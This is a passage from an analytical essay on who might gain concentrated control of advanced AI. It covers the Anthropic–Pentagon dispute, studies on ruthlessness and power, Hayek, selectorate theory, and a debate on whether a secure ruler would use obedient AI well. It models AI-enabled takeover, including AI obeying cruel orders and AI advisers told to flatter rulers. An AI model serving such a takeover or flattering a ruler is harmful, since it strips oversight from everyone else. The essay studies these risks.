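Part of the conflict comes from the wording of the laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of section 3252, which has a narrower definition. But the judges also disagreed about the government's motives. In California, Judge Rita Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a threat. Michael had also told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal the day after the formal designation. The appeals court thought Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was enough to explain the exclusion.

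Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals court's decision, arguing that Congress had meant the 2018 law to cover deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The designation under the 2018 law stands until it does.

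### What a developer can insist on

The dispute shows that a developer has little power over a model it has already handed over. The restrictions on military use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the department was asking Claude to do. Its influence came from its ability to train the next version or refuse to supply it. The appeals court relied on the same point when it said that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

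That influence is weaker when the customer has alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. A government that can choose among several developers can give its work to the one with the fewest conditions. This favours companies willing to accept the government's terms, whether out of respect for elected officials or out of greed. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking designation. Developers that began with different principles could then end up offering the same terms.

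The government could also impose large costs without taking anything over. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the designation. A smaller or less successful developer might have given in.

But the government didn't take control of Anthropic or its AI. It never used the Defense Production Act against the company, so no court has decided whether it could have forced Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic continued to train new models and later sold shares to the public. Officials kept talking to the company about Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi,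 2026) reported that the administration was still not entirely united in September on how to treat Anthropic.

The stakes were also lower than they would be in a contest for a decisive advantage. The department was willing to exclude Anthropic because it thought other companies' AI was good enough. If one developer had a system that no rival could match, excluding that developer would mean giving up the system, so a government would have a much stronger reason to compel the developer or take it over. But the developer would also have more bargaining power, because the government couldn't turn to a competitor. The 2026 dispute doesn't show which of these effects would be stronger.

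It also doesn't show that control by the government would be worse than control by the company. The appeals court's majority held that, "in our Republic", the President and the Secretary of War must balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That may reassure people who fear unaccountable executives, but those who fear mass surveillance may think the company's restrictions were protecting the public from the state. In either case, a donor who backed Anthropic because of its values would have had no say in how the department used Claude.

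Courts did limit what the government could do. Lin suspended the original measures within a month, and the government had to defend its reasons in public. But in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". Their ruling came more than six months after the designation. If AI progressed fast enough for a lead to become decisive within months, a government could take control of the technology before a court decided whether it was entitled to.

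## Do ruthless people gain power more often than others?

Whoever ends up in control of advanced AI, whether a chief executive, an insider or a head of state, will probably have risen through some organisation first. Psychological studies of who rises in ordinary workplaces suggest that ruthless people do about as well as anyone else. Revolutions and power struggles inside dictatorships may favour them much more, but the evidence for this is mainly arguments and famous cases.

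### Getting ahead at work

In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) traced people who had filled in personality questionnaires as students at American universities. About 14 years later, on average, they asked these people about their power at work, measured by influence over decisions, control over subordinates and rank.

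Psychologists call people disagreeable if they tend to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. Disagreeable people are also more inclined to deceive and manipulate others, so the trait is close to ruthlessness. The students answered before their careers began, which helps because having power may itself make people more disagreeable.

In the first study, of 457 people, each standard deviation of disagreeableness was associated with only 0.045 standard deviations more power. In the second, of 214 people, the figure was 0.020. Neither result is distinguishable from zero. Extraversion had a clear effect of about 0.25 in both studies. Anderson and colleagues registered their analysis plans in advance. In the second study they also collected ratings from 540 coworkers, so the result doesn't rely on disagreeable people describing their own power honestly.

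The studies can't rule out a small advantage, since their margins of error reach about 0.15. But even an advantage that large would have little effect on the winner's values. If ruthlessness has a correlation of −0.5 with good values, as in the earlier example, the winner among ten contenders would have values only about 0.12 standard deviations below average.

The second study also suggests why disagreeable people gained no more power than others. Participants and their colleagues rated how often each participant behaved in various ways at work. People who intimidated others had somewhat more power (a correlation of 0.21), but so did people who were generous and caring (0.36). Disagreeable people were more intimidating than others and less generous. Anderson and colleagues estimate that aggression raised the link between disagreeableness and power by 0.11 and that lack of generosity lowered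 it by 0.16, so the two roughly cancelled out.

Building alliances with influential people had the strongest link with power, at 0.49, and disagreeable people did no more of it than anyone else. A ruthless person who was also good at making allies might therefore do very well. Disagreeable people reached powerful positions as often as agreeable ones, so employers weren't keeping them out.

In the first study, disagreeableness seemed to help slightly more in organisations with a combative culture, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In the second study, the difference was even smaller.

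These participants were mostly between 28 and 44, and few were likely to be running large organisations. The first study also excluded anyone at an organisation with fewer than five employees, so it would have missed the founder of a new start-up. Both studies were also too small to provide much evidence about extreme personalities. *What is malevolence* puts the prevalence of psychopathy in the general population at about 2% or more. At 2%, the two studies together would have included only about 13 psychopaths.

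Older research found similar results. *Personality and leadership* (2002) combined results from 73 samples and found that leadership had a correlation of 0.31 with extraversion and 0.08 with agreeableness, so agreeable people had, if anything, a slight advantage. That analysis counted both becoming a leader and leading effectively.

### Psychopathy and narcissism

Disagreeableness is a broad trait, and some of the *dark traits* (narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism) might do more to help people gain power. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. The advantage in becoming a leader appeared among men but hardly at all among women.

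Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths staff every executive suite. But in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms argued that organisations were failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies. They found this worrying because corporate and political leaders have so much power.

The result also depends on what counts as becoming a leader. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator*, a study of why people want to lead, found that psychopathy was linked to the number of leadership positions people had held but not to whether their peers saw them as informal leaders. Psychopathic people may be better at impressing whoever makes appointments than at winning over their colleagues. If so, they would have a better chance of leading a company whose staff have little say over who runs it.

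Narcissists tend to make good first impressions. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined 18 samples totalling 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and being seen as a leader. The correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer, although this difference could be due to chance. In one experiment the paper describes, members of a discussion group found narcissists confident and entertaining at the first meeting but hostile and arrogant several weeks later.

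Extraversion explains all of narcissists' advantage in being seen as leaders. It correlates at 0.55 with narcissism and 0.33 with being seen as a leader. If narcissists stood out only because they were outgoing, we would expect narcissism and being seen as a leader to correlate at about 0.18 (0.55 × 0.33), slightly more than the 0.16 that Grijalva and colleagues found. Self-importance and a willingness to exploit people added nothing. Most of the samples were undergraduates, many in short group exercises, so the results are better evidence of who impresses strangers than of who gains lasting power.

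### Who wants power

Ruthless people could still be common among the powerful if they are more likely to seek power. Economists have tested a version of this idea by measuring the honesty of students who want government jobs.

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2014), 669 students in Bangalore, India, each rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results, earning more money for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but about a third reported totals so high that an honest person would get them less than 1% of the time. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job.

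Scores in the dice game seem to correlate with dishonesty outside the laboratory. Hanna and Wang also gave the game to 165 government nurses whose attendance researchers had checked at random over two years. Nurses with above-average scores were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent.

In Denmark, one of the world's least corrupt countries, the pattern is the opposite. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues played a similar game with law, economics and political science students at the University of Copenhagen (*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, 2019). The students won money for guessing a die roll, but reported their guess only after seeing the result. Those who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others.

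Motives explain part of the Danish result. Dishonest students cared more about pay, and the private sector paid better. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between jobs at different hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more dishonest students to the public sector. *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, by Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues, studied 1,091 prospective public employees in ten countries and found more cheating in the countries with more corruption.

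The kind of person a job attracts therefore seems to depend on what the job offers. A small AI research group with modest salaries and an idealistic purpose may attract people like the Danish civil servants. A company worth more than a trillion dollars offers much more to people who want money or influence, even if its stated purpose hasn't changed. The effects in these studies are modest, though. In the earlier example with ten contenders, the ruthless ones were nine times as likely as the others to compete for control. The Indian results show much smaller differences, although wanting a secure government post is very different from wanting to rule the world.

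Studies of people who seek more power than civil servants have are less reassuring. Holistic News' *The Dark Side of Leadership Is No Accident* describes research finding that people with dark traits were drawn to leadership roles, especially in business, politics and law. *What is malevolence* cites a survey in which candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of dark traits. The gap is large, but candidates and students differ in age and experience, and the survey used only six questions. It also can't show whether ruthless people were more likely to run or parties preferred them. *Who Runs?*, a study of honesty in politics, notes that party members usually pick the candidates before voters have any choice.

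### Why Hayek thought the worst would get on top

Employees and election candidates compete under rules that someone else enforces, but a contest for control of advanced AI might not have such rules. The economist Friedrich Hayek considered a contest without such rules in "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944).

Hayek argued that a government trying to plan a whole economy needs agreement on a single set of goals, but no majority agrees on one. As people lose patience with parliamentary delay, power goes to whoever can assemble the largest group that does agree and is willing to impose its plan on everyone else.

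He gives three reasons why this group will probably contain the worst people in society. The more educated people are, the more their tastes and opinions differ, so a large group with uniform views will tend to have low standards. Its leader can enlarge it by recruiting gullible people who have no strong convictions. And people find it easier to unite against an enemy than behind a constructive programme, so the leader will usually offer them someone to hate.

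Hayek also describes self-selection. He says that before the fascists took power in Germany and Italy, the socialist parties refused to take responsibility for government because they wouldn't use the methods their own plans required, and that less scrupulous people then used those methods. He makes a similar argument about officials. A dictatorship needs people to carry out cruel orders, and since decent people will refuse, it will promote those who are willing.

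Hayek's argument has a mixed record. He thought that even well-meaning planners would have to choose between abandoning their plans and becoming dictators. After the Second World War, British governments nationalised major industries and planned much of the economy, but they still held elections and left office when they lost. Hayek's defenders can reply that Britain never attempted the comprehensive planning he had in mind. That reply makes his argument harder to refute, but it also means the argument applies to fewer governments.

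Hayek's argument about mass movements applies less well to AI. A company needs only a few thousand highly educated people to build a powerful AI system, and he thought such people were the least likely to follow a demagogue. His point about scruples applies much better. If controlling advanced AI requires deceiving a government or defying a court, only people willing to do so can gain control.

### Rulers who need few supporters

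Selectorate theory explains how a bad ruler can stay in power. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). (A different Bueno de Mesquita co-wrote the model of AI firms described earlier.) In the theory, every ruler depends on a *winning coalition*, the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. The coalition comes from the *selectorate*, everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler. A winning coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

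Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend in a country of a million people. Spending it on public services would give each person benefits worth $200. A ruler who needs 600,000 supporters could instead give them about $167 each in cash, but they would prefer the public services. A ruler who needs only 1,000 supporters could give them $100,000 each. With these invented numbers, bribery becomes the better strategy once the ruler needs fewer than 500,000 supporters.

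A small coalition is also more loyal if many people could replace its members. Suppose the 1,000 supporters come from a selectorate of 100,000. A supporter who helps a challenger take over can't be sure of a place in the new coalition, and would have a 1% chance if the challenger chose at random from the selectorate. The ruler can therefore keep supporters loyal for much less than $100,000 each and spend the rest on anything, including personal luxuries or a war.

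The theory assumes that all rulers want to keep their positions, not that bad people win power. It predicts that the same person would govern differently with a different coalition. Leopold II, for example, was a constitutional king in Belgium, where parliament and voters limited what he could do. In the Congo, which he ruled as a personal possession, his agents used forced labour and terror to collect rubber.

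In selectorate theory, the number of supporters a ruler needs still affects who is likely to be in power at any given time. Where rulers need broad support, some of those who govern badly will lose office. Where they need only a few supporters, governing badly is much less likely to remove them, and a ruler can fail most of the population for decades. Ruthless people might therefore keep power longer in a dictatorship than in a democracy, even if they were no better at gaining it.

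### Dictators with dark traits

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that people with strong dark traits often rise to power. They cite Hitler, Mao, Stalin and seven other dictators as examples, and think such people may also be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. One reason is that narcissists and Machiavellians tend to be obsessed with power or fame. Another is that dark traits may help people gain power.

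Other writers suggest that ruthlessness helps more under some conditions than others. *What is malevolence* cites the political scientist Jeff Colgan, who argued in 2013 that revolutionary politics selects for ambitious, ruthless and risk-tolerant leaders. It also points out that the impulsive side of psychopathy is associated with prison and homelessness, so someone who is callous but patient would be more likely to succeed in politics.

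Stalin fits that description. He became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, a post that gave him great influence over appointments. Lenin, already seriously ill, soon advised the party to remove him, calling him too rude. Senior delegates heard this advice after Lenin's death in 1924, but two other leaders, Zinoviev and Kamenev, helped Stalin keep his job because they were more afraid of Trotsky. Once Trotsky was weak, Stalin joined Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and by the end of 1929 he had defeated Bukharin too. He later had all three former allies shot, and an agent of his secret police killed Trotsky in Mexico.

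Much of Stalin's rise depended on skills that also help people in ordinary organisations. He gave people jobs, made alliances and for years appeared more moderate than his rivals. He was ruthless in how readily he turned on allies once he no longer needed them. In Anderson and colleagues' terms, he was unusually good at political behaviour and hid how little he cared about others.

It is harder to say whether the most ruthless contender won. Trotsky had helped crush a rebellion by sailors at Kronstadt in 1921 and written a book defending political terror. The revolution and civil war had already removed most people who would not kill for the cause, as Colgan's argument would predict. Among those who remained, control over appointments may have mattered more than differences in ruthlessness. Bukharin's defeat is the best evidence that ruthlessness helped, because he opposed taking grain from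 the peasants by force.

Stalin also had sincere convictions. He repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before the revolution, as *What is malevolence* points out. Someone looking for a committed communist to support in 1917 could reasonably have chosen him. A contender's sincere belief in a cause is therefore poor evidence that they would be safe with unlimited power.

Althaus and Baumann also list rulers who rose within fairly autocratic systems and did comparatively well: Juan Carlos I of Spain, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. If lawless contests select for dark traits, we might expect these rulers to have gained power more gently than the dictators did. The table compares how they gained it.

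| Main route to power | Rulers with strong dark traits, according to Althaus and Baumann | Comparatively benign rulers |
|---|---|---|
| War | Mao, Pol Pot | Atatürk |
| Struggle or promotion within a ruling party | Stalin, Saddam Hussein, Ceaușescu | Gorbachev |
| Election or legal appointment | Hitler, Mussolini, François Duvalier | Lee Kuan Yew |
| Choice of an earlier ruler or a foreign power | Kim Il-sung, Kim Jong-il | Juan Carlos I, Marcus Aurelius |

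The two lists give little support to the idea that lawless contests produce worse rulers, because both include people who took every kind of route to power. Franco picked Juan Carlos as his successor, and the emperor Antoninus Pius adopted Marcus Aurelius as his heir, so neither had to win a contest. But Kim Jong-il also owed his position to an earlier ruler, his father, and Atatürk came to power through war. The routes are also hard to classify. Hitler and Mussolini, for example, took office legally, but both had private armies that attacked their opponents.

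Some of the benign rulers were ruthless too. Lee's government detained opponents without trial, and courts under Atatürk sentenced political opponents to death. Both men show that a ruler can use ruthless methods without having bad long-term aims.

A more serious problem with using these lists as evidence is that Althaus and Baumann chose the rulers to illustrate an argument and don't compare them with the people who lost. To show that dark traits help, we would need to know how many equally ruthless people tried to gain power and ended up in prison, in exile or in a minor post.

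Hindsight also affects judgements about personality. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that journalists and historians may notice signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. In an invented example, 10% of dictators have extreme dark traits. Biographers recognise the traits in nine in ten of these dictators, but also see them in 40% of the others because of the terrible things they did. The biographers would then attribute extreme dark traits to 45% of all dictators. If 2% of people in general have these traits, the true odds of having them are about five times as high for a dictator as for other people, but the odds based on the biographies would be about forty times as high.

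Some of the evidence is hard to dismiss as hindsight. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler ordered that the executions of men who had plotted to kill him be filmed. But both men did these things long after gaining power, so their actions are better evidence of what they had become than of what helped them rise.

### Which kind of contest AI resembles

The contest among AI companies currently resembles ordinary business more than revolutionary Russia. A company needs investors, customers and researchers whom rivals would gladly hire. Courts enforce contracts, and executives who lose usually keep their freedom and money. Here, mistreating colleagues or cheating partners works against a person, as disagreeable behavior did in Anderson and colleagues' studies.

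The need for support gives leaders a reason to be good to the people whose support matters, but it gives outsiders only limited protection. A chief executive might be generous to employees and honest with investors but careless about risks to everyone else.

The contenders also include heads of state, who may have come through a much rougher contest for power. If a government takes control of the leading AI project, whoever already leads that government will be in charge. How ruthless that person is will depend more on the country's politics than on anything the company's supporters did.

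Anderson and colleagues themselves ask whether disagreeableness might help people gain power in an organisation where social relationships matter little. An AI developer could become such an organisation late in the race, if AI replaces most of its staff.

By their estimates, if being ungenerous no longer reduced people's power but aggression helped as much as before, the correlation between disagreeableness and power would be about 0.11. The earlier formula, with the same assumption about values, then implies that the winner among ten contenders would have values only about 0.09 standard deviations below average. If aggression also became three times as useful, because nobody was left to punish it, the correlation would be about 0.34 and the shortfall about 0.26. Removing the need for cooperation may therefore matter less than removing the penalties for force and deceit. These figures are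 extrapolated from office life and could be far too low for a contest in which one successful betrayal brings permanent control.

Automation could affect all the arguments about dictators. Under selectorate theory, a ruler whose soldiers and officials were obedient AI systems would need hardly any supporters, and so could govern badly with almost no risk of losing power. Hayek expected dictators to promote cruel people, but such a ruler wouldn't need to, since AI systems could carry out cruel orders.

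Most people able to exploit these conditions would have reached the top while cooperation still mattered. This should help, because some openly ruthless people would have failed by then. But it would do little to stop someone who behaved well only while it was useful, as Stalin did with his allies. Althaus and Baumann expect the most dangerous people to have the self-control and social skill to avoid detection, and point out that they could easily lie on psychologists' questionnaires.

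A contender's good conduct is the strongest evidence of character when bad conduct would go unpunished. Backers may see little good conduct of this kind before AI replaces the contender's staff. After that, the first clear evidence of the leader's character might come too late to act on.

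## Would a ruthless winner use secure control badly?

Premise 3 is that the traits that win contests go with worse values or worse use of power. Ruthless people's behavior while competing doesn't settle this, because a winner with a decisive advantage might have no competitors left. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2026 that such a ruler would probably become a better person. He made the argument in a written debate with a pseudonymous opponent, who expects terrible results if one or a few people are put in charge of powerful AI.

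### Why secure power might improve a ruler

Herd thinks the great majority of people, including most psychopaths, wish others more good than harm. He blames the enormous harm rulers have done on their circumstances. They feared that rivals would overthrow them and perhaps torture them and their families. They wanted other people's labour and land, and their advisers told them what they wanted to hear.

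Russian nobles lived off their serfs and would have become poor if they had freed them. Herd thinks some of the worst abuse came from nobles who faced financial ruin, though he says everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. Herd estimates that under dictatorships, famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. He admits the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler didn't want but was willing to accept.

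Suppose a ruler had an obedient AI that was far more capable than any human and had no rival. Nobody could overthrow this ruler, machines would do all the work, and the AI could answer any question truthfully. The ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing. To use invented numbers, if the ruler commanded a million times today's world output and cared about other people only enough to spend a thousandth of it on them, they would still receive a thousand times today's world output.

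The argument so far doesn't need the ruler's character to change, but Herd also makes the more ambitious claim that secure power "purifies" people. Over decades or centuries, the ruler would hear criticism, ask the AI whether the critics had a point, and make their own beliefs and values more consistent. Herd thinks most people would rather be remembered as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy. He expects most rulers to end up wanting freedom and happiness for everyone, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. But when a critic challenged this, he replied that nobody's values needed to change, because the average person's values would already be good enough. His optimism therefore rests more on generosity that takes little sacrifice than on moral growth.

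Herd concedes that competition for power favours worse people and makes them worse. He thinks powerful people have somewhat worse temperaments than average, but would usually improve enough after winning to outweigh this. He estimates a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one powerful person gained lasting control of superintelligent AI, and a 1–10% chance that a truly horrible person would take control, with horrible results. These estimates imply that a mediocre future is very unlikely, and he thinks a ruler would eventually abandon one for something more interesting.

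He calls the psychological evidence for his view indirect, and says we can learn little from historical rulers because none of them had secure, unlimited power. He would also prefer that nobody build such an AI until people have better plans for it.

### What might go wrong

Herd's opponent thinks that people fare worse the less power they have over their ruler, and cites the contrast between Leopold II's rule in Belgium and in the Congo. A ruler with advanced AI wouldn't need forced labour as Leopold did, but the early United States didn't need Native Americans either, and treated them terribly. Herd answers that Americans wanted Native Americans' land, and a ruler with whole galaxies to use would have no such motive. His opponent accepts that a ruler that rich could easily spare some resources for favourite creatures, but doubts that existing people would be among them, since the ruler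 could design new creatures.

Advanced AI would end a ruler's need for other people's cooperation, which would remove the reasons to exploit them but also a reason to look after them. How they were treated would then depend on what the ruler wanted, as Herd himself says. His opponent thinks that how people use their wealth now sets an upper limit on their natural generosity, and that rich societies' failure to prevent homelessness shows the limit is low. Herd replies that this evidence comes from a world of scarcity, and that even a tiny share left for everyone else would be enormous once machines could produce almost anything.

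Abundance helps less against a ruler who wants to change people. A ruler who sincerely wanted everyone to flourish might force gay people through conversion therapy or try to remake humanity to fit an ideology. Extra resources wouldn't remove that motive, because it doesn't come from scarcity.

Herd relies on the AI adviser to correct mistakes like these, but his opponent expects rulers to choose a flatterer. The opponent cites the US government's demand that Anthropic remove restrictions on Claude. The comparison is loose, because the government wanted fewer limits on what it could do with Claude, not more flattering advice. Herd replies that a superintelligent AI wouldn't flatter anyone by accident, so a ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked. But he acknowledges elsewhere that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that this may lead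 rulers to tell their AI to flatter them. The request might not feel like self-deception, since a ruler could ask only for shorter and more encouraging briefings.

An honest adviser might not be enough either. One reader of the debate pointed out that an AI could truthfully tell a ruler that studying Confucianism, Christianity or some new ideology would make them feel more fulfilled, and so lead to a quite different outcome from the one Herd expects. The same reader doubted that a comfortable ruler would bother to improve, comparing them to a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for and never matures unless they ask to.

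Herd's argument also depends on early mistakes being reversible. He accepts that the first years, decades or even centuries might be rough, but a ruler who kills their opponents early on can't bring them back, however much they later reflect. A ruler could also use AI to alter their own mind and lose the curiosity or doubt that would have led them to improve.

Suppose that each year the ruler has a 1% chance of beginning serious moral reflection and a 0.5% chance of doing something that permanently prevents it. Reflection then comes first about two times in three (1 ÷ 1.5), and living for a million years doesn't improve those odds. Herd argues that a secure ruler is unlikely to commit to a fixed path, because that would mean giving up freedom. This is reasonable for deliberate commitments, but it doesn't cover killings or a change to the ruler's mind that goes wrong.

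Finally, a ruler may not feel secure. According to the review *On power and its corrupting effects*, people who might lose a powerful position show an unhealthy cardiovascular response. Someone who had beaten every rival might still worry about insiders, theft or whether the AI was really obedient. Fear could therefore keep shaping their decisions long after victory, including their most important ones.

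### Experiments that give people power

Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, the respect a person receives from others, was associated with less. Such an association can't show whether power makes people behave badly or people who behave badly seek power. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

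*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) did this in two experiments with real money. The first involved 478 business students in Switzerland. Of these, 162 became leaders and decided how to divide money between themselves and one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or gain 50 points by taking 60 from the follower. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and reduced their followers' total by 180.

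Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% chance of choosing to enrich themselves at their followers' expense. Having either more followers or more options raised this to about 60%, and having both raised it to 78%.

These effects are large, but more power also changed the gains and harms of acting selfishly. The fourth option tripled the most a leader could gain, so it increased temptation as well as power. With three followers, taking the 50 points caused the same total loss but spread it over three people, so each lost only 20 points. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each person.

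The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the selfish option. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each, during which 72 of them received more power in two steps. Among leaders who hadn't endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those with little power avoided it throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

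In the study by Bendahan and colleagues, people who scored high on honesty in a personality test at first made fewer selfish choices, but there was no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. The effect was stronger in leaders with high testosterone. The testosterone result needs caution because *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a study of a large group of young adults, found no link between testosterone and how much people shared in a similar game.

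The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments had little to fear, because they were anonymous and their followers couldn't retaliate. They also knew exactly what each choice would cost other people. So two of the causes Herd blames for rulers' cruelty, fear and bad information, were mostly absent, yet many leaders still took the money. The remaining cause was scarcity, since leaders could gain only at their followers' expense. If Herd is right that a secure ruler would be less cruel, abundance must be the main reason.

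Results from other experiments are less consistent. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people. Overall, giving people a temporary sense of power did not significantly change how much they helped, shared or cooperated. Power increased this behaviour by 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see it and reduced it by 0.37 when nobody could, although the reduction was not quite statistically significant.

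This contrast rests on only 23 of the 106 results. Four of the ten results for visible behaviour form two pairs with identical sample sizes and proportions of women, so they seem to come from two experiments counted twice, once from an unpublished source and once from a journal article. The other six average about 0.6, so the positive effect probably doesn't depend on the double counting. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* reports a similar pattern. Film clips that aroused people's desire for power made them more generous to a stranger in need, but the effect depended on whether the experimenter was watching. If powerful people are generous mainly when it earns them admiration, a ruler who didn't need anyone's good opinion would have less reason to be generous.

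The corrupting effect of power may also be smaller than early experiments suggested. *When those who know do share* reports three experiments on whether power leads people to withhold important information from their group. The correlation was 0.24 in the first experiment, 0.14 in the second and 0.09 in the third, and only the first was statistically significant.

Power may strengthen whatever tendencies a person already has, which could explain the mixed results. Tyler Sabey, who led a review of more than 400 studies, compares power to caffeine in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). The review linked power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers describe an experiment in which students wrote down either good or bad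 thoughts about cheating. Power made the first group cheat more and the second group cheat less. This explanation is probably only partial, because it doesn't fit well with the finding that honest leaders were no better protected from the effect of power.

None of these experiments can test what centuries of absolute power would do to someone. Most were brief and had low stakes, and even in Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, leaders earned only about $59 on average. They also gave power to people who hadn't fought for it. If power strengthens existing tendencies, someone who had lied and betrayed people to win might respond worse than a randomly chosen student. The experiments are better evidence of how a ruler might behave soon after victory, and those early decisions may be the hardest to reverse.

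### Three kinds of ruthless winner

Some people are ruthless only as a means to an end. A contender might deceive regulators, for instance, because they believe a rival's victory would be a catastrophe. Herd's argument works best for this kind of winner, since the reason for deceit disappears once the rival has lost. Premise 3 is also weakest for this kind of winner, because someone with contempt for rules can still have generous aims, as Davidson pointed out when comparing human and AI takeovers.

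How a ruthless winner uses secure control depends largely on why they wanted it. Winning is enough if they only wanted to keep a dangerous rival from power. But a winner who wanted to build an ideal society still has to build it, and people who don't fit the plan become obstacles to a ruler who has already shown a willingness to hurt those who stand in the way. Backers should therefore ask whether a contender's aims can succeed without the consent of the people affected, and what the contender would do if those people refused.

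Other ruthless people are indifferent, wishing others neither good nor harm. They treat people well only while people are useful, so advanced AI would remove their reason to do so. Herd's calculation holds for a ruler who spends a thousandth of a vast fortune on others, but not for one who spends nothing. He thinks complete indifference is rare, because the average person gives a little to charity, but it may be more common among those who win a ruthless contest.

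An honest adviser would do little to improve an indifferent ruler, who could know all about other people's suffering and still not care. Such a ruler might neglect people without harming them if the places where they lived were of no use, but could drive humanity extinct if he or she wanted Earth's land or energy for some project.

The worst winners would be sadists and people set on revenge. They hurt others for its own sake, so they would have no reason to stop once they were safe and rich. The conditions that Herd expects to improve most rulers would make these more dangerous. Nobody could retaliate, cruelty would require almost no sacrifice, and a capable AI would prevent the blunders that have brought down other cruel rulers. Reflection might not help, because Herd expects it to make a person's values more consistent, which would be harmful if those values are mostly malicious. One of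 his critics pointed out that a little malice can cause enormous suffering if a little kindness can create enormous happiness.

Herd agrees that such a ruler would be a disaster. He thinks fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but that malevolent people are more common among the powerful. If 1% of contenders were sadists and the contest multiplied their odds of winning by five, about 5% of winners would be sadists, within his 1–10% range. The earlier example's 27-fold increase would make it 21%, though an effect that large seems plausible only in a lawless struggle.

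Revenge is a more common motive than sadism. People who are kind to their friends can still be cruel to their enemies, and someone who has just won a bitter struggle will have plenty of enemies. Herd doubts that anyone could hold a grudge for centuries, but a ruler could do irreversible harm to their enemies in their first week in power.

A small chance of such a winner could outweigh a large chance of a good one if the ruler caused enough suffering. If the chance of a very bad outcome is 1%, the lower end of Herd's range, the harm would have to be 99 times as great as the benefit of a good outcome to cancel out the expected benefit. At 10%, the upper end, it would have to be only nine times as great. Someone who thinks extreme suffering matters much more than an equal amount of happiness could therefore accept all of Herd's estimates and still reject his optimism.

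## Does the argument defeat the case for backing one group?

How a ruthless winner would behave matters to a backer only in comparison with the alternatives. The backer needs to know how much better the actor they support would do than the other possible winners, and how both compare with a future in which nobody gains control.

### When concentration is worth aiming for

Let *G* be the value of the future if the intended actor wins control of advanced AI, *B* its value if another contender does, and *P* its value if power stays shared. Each is an average that allows for the chance of disaster, and zero means a future with no value, such as extinction. Let *q* be the chance that a single winner, if there is one, turns out to be the intended actor. Concentrated control is then worth *qG* + (1 − *q*)*B* on average. If *P* lies between *B* and *G*, concentration beats shared power only if

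*q* > (*P* − *B*)/(*G* − *B*).

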